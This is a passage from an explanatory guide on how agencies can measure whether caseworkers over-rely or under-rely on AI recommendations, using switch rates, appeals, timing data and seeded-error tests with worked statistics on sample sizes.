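If an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, accepting them all leaves 50 wrong decisions. Overriding 50 recommendations would reduce that number only if more than half of the overrides were correct, assuming that overriding a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision and overriding a right one to a wrong decision. Caseworkers who picked 50 cases at random would catch two or three of the mistakes and leave about 95 wrong decisions. An agency that set a minimum override rate to prove that its staff were thinking could therefore end up with more wrong decisions.

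### Measuring who was right when they disagreed

If caseworkers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation, the agency can count how often they switch. Raees and Papangelis point out that this "switch fraction" is also a poor measure by itself. Of the 22 experiments in their review, eight reported it and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure separates correct advice from incorrect advice.

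Take 30 cases in which a caseworker and the system disagree at first. The system is right in 20 and the caseworker in 10. Here are two invented caseworkers who each switch 21 times:

| | Selective caseworker | Unselective caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Switch fraction | 70% | 70% |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 55% |
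| Relative self-reliance | 90% | 0% |
| Right in the end | 29 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Relative AI reliance is 100% minus the under-reliance rate, and relative self-reliance is 100% minus the over-reliance rate. The caseworker in the earlier example of 100 cases would score 75% on the first and 40% on the second. The last row is accuracy after initial disagreement, which five of the reviewed experiments reported.

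The term "over-reliance" can include following correct advice. Two of the experiments used what Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, in which someone who gives up a wrong answer for the system's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance". An agency that reads about over-reliance in a supplier's evaluation should check that the word refers to mistakes.

The review also describes work by Morrison and colleagues on correct advice that comes with a wrong explanation. In casework, a refusal letter could give the correct decision but cite the wrong rule. If an agency counts that letter as "right", it will miss an error that could mislead the applicant about whether to appeal.

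Asking caseworkers to record a first judgment before they see the recommendation helps measure reliance, but it is also a form of cognitive forcing and may change how they treat the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this two-step procedure, but many offices show the recommendation from the start. To measure reliance in those offices without changing the order of work, the agency has to compare similar caseworkers who see right, wrong or no advice on the same case, as Gosciak and colleagues did with food-benefit questions.

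The agency first has to establish which recommendations were right. Two experienced officers could decide a random sample of cases again from the original documents, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. They will sometimes disagree, particularly on questions such as whether tracking someone is proportionate, and the agency should report those cases separately instead of forcing an answer. The workload is a bigger problem. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the officers would have to redo about 1,000 cases to find 50 wrong recommendations.

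### Time and appeals

Some evidence is easier to collect because the software already holds it. For example, the software can record how long staff spend on each document. A very short time can rule out a proper review, as the 1.2 seconds per claim did at Cigna. A longer time proves less, because a caseworker may leave the transcript open while she answers the phone. If managers set a minimum time, she may wait it out before clicking.

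Time spent on documents can be more useful when the agency compares it across kinds of case. If staff spend four minutes on the documents behind a proposed grant and 20 seconds on those behind a proposed refusal, the pattern resembles the recruiting manager's neglect of red candidates. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as refusals that depend on a single missing form, so the agency should look at some of the files before drawing a conclusion.

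Appeals provide a judgment from outside the team, and applicants often raise facts that the first officer missed. But few people appeal against a mistake in their favour, and many with good grounds never appeal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, 20 people appeal and 12 win. The 60% success rate is a poor guide to the share of refusals that were wrong, which is 10%, and the appeals reveal at most 12 of the 100 mistakes. Some appeals also succeed because of evidence that the first officer never had.

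An agency can still learn from successful appeals. For each one, it could check what the system recommended, whether the missing fact was already in the file, and whether the officer opened the document that contained it. Ten appeals won because of payslips that staff had not opened would suggest a fault in the screen. A fall in appeals would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that decisions have improved or that more applicants are discouraged from appealing.

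### Testing with seeded errors

An agency can avoid most of the work of searching for natural mistakes by seeding errors. It starts with closed cases on which experts agree, removes identifying details, and attaches wrong recommendations to some cases and correct ones to the rest. Caseworkers then decide the cases in a copy of their usual software. They should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which recommendations are wrong.

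No seeded error may reach a real person, so the test copy must have no connection to the systems that send letters, change payments or start enforcement. The agency must not put a wrong recommendation into a real applicant's live claim, even though this would be more realistic and even if a supervisor plans to intercept it. The interception could fail, and the test would delay the claim. The agency must also keep the invented outcomes out of applicants' records, its official statistics and any data it uses to train a model.

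Errors planted to test caseworkers should resemble the system's real mistakes. If the system's usual mistake is to use an outdated income figure, a test full of absurd answers will make caseworkers seem better at catching errors than they are. A good test might include old payroll records, misapplied rules and summaries that leave out a letter. The agency should record results for each kind of error separately, since a caseworker may catch every old payroll record and miss every omission.

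Testing whether caseworkers catch discrimination needs a different design, because no single file reveals it. The agency can give all its caseworkers the same file, but with a woman's name for half of them and a man's for the other half, and attach a harsher recommendation to one version. If the decisions differ in the same way as the recommendations, the caseworkers have passed the bias in the recommendations on to the applicant.

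Caseworkers may be more careful in a test than they are at work. If a third of the test recommendations are wrong, they will soon notice and, according to the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, check more. The agency can reduce this effect by mixing the wrong recommendations with many right ones, though each test then takes longer. A low rate of over-reliance in a test is best read as an optimistic estimate for the office, but a high rate is a concern in any setting.

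#### How precise is the result?

Suppose caseworkers see 50 seeded errors and follow 30. Their over-reliance rate, as measured by the final decisions, is 60%. The usual approximate 95% interval for a proportion p from n independent cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If caseworkers follow 30 of 50 incorrect recommendations in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is roughly 46% to 74%. The agency can conclude that it has a serious problem, but not whether staff follow slightly under half of such errors or nearly three-quarters.

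An agency might next want to know whether a new screen reduces the rate to 40%. It should assign caseworkers to the old or new screen at random. If staff could choose, the keenest might try the new one first, and their results would make it look better than it is. A common standard is 80% power, meaning that a real fall of this size would produce a statistically significant result in four tests out of five. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeded cases needed for each screen is

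n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97.

The 0.5 is the average of the two rates, and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. Smaller improvements take far more cases to detect. A fall from 60% to 50% would need about 390 cases per screen.

These numbers treat every case as independent, but cases decided by the same person are not. One caseworker may check everything while another accepts everything, so ten cases from one person contain less information than one case from each of ten people. If each caseworker decides m seeded cases, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are (0 for no more alike than anyone else's, 1 for identical), the agency should multiply the sample by about

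1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With ρ at an assumed 0.1, the requirements for each screen become:

| Seeded cases per caseworker | Seeded cases needed | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 |
| 5 | 136 | 28 |
| 10 | 185 | 19 |
| 20 | 282 | 15 |

A small office can't recruit 97 caseworkers for each screen, but a medium-sized one might find 19. The agency could also have everyone use both screens in random order, which removes much of the effect of differences between caseworkers. However, a caseworker who spots a seeded error on one screen may become more suspicious on the other.

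#### Counting rejected good advice

A new screen may also make staff reject more correct advice, as the stern warning did in the example of 100 cases. If 50 of every 1,000 real recommendations are wrong, reducing over-reliance from 60% to 40% prevents ten wrong decisions. But if staff also rejected one percentage point more of the 950 correct recommendations, they would make nine or ten new mistakes. That would cancel almost the entire gain, assuming that each such rejection led to a wrong decision and that all mistakes are equally bad.

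A seeded-error test is too small to detect a one-point change like that. If staff normally reject 10% of correct recommendations, detecting a rise to 11% would take nearly 15,000 correct recommendations for each screen. A large agency could collect that many from ordinary work, without seeding errors, by randomly assigning the two screens to staff.

The override rate becomes useful when combined with the seeded test. In this example, the ten extra mistakes that staff catch would raise the override rate by one percentage point. If the rate rose by two points, the other point would have come from staff rejecting correct advice, and the new screen would not have reduced the total number of mistakes. An agency might still choose the new screen if it prevented wrongful refusals and the mistakes it introduced led only to extra requests for documents.

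Raees and Papangelis note that few studies track how reliance changes over time, so an agency should repeat its test once caseworkers are used to the new screen. It should report results for teams, not individuals. A caseworker who follows six of ten seeded errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%, which is too uncertain for an appraisal. Caseworkers who expect the score to count against them would also have a good reason to reject any recommendation that looked slightly doubtful.
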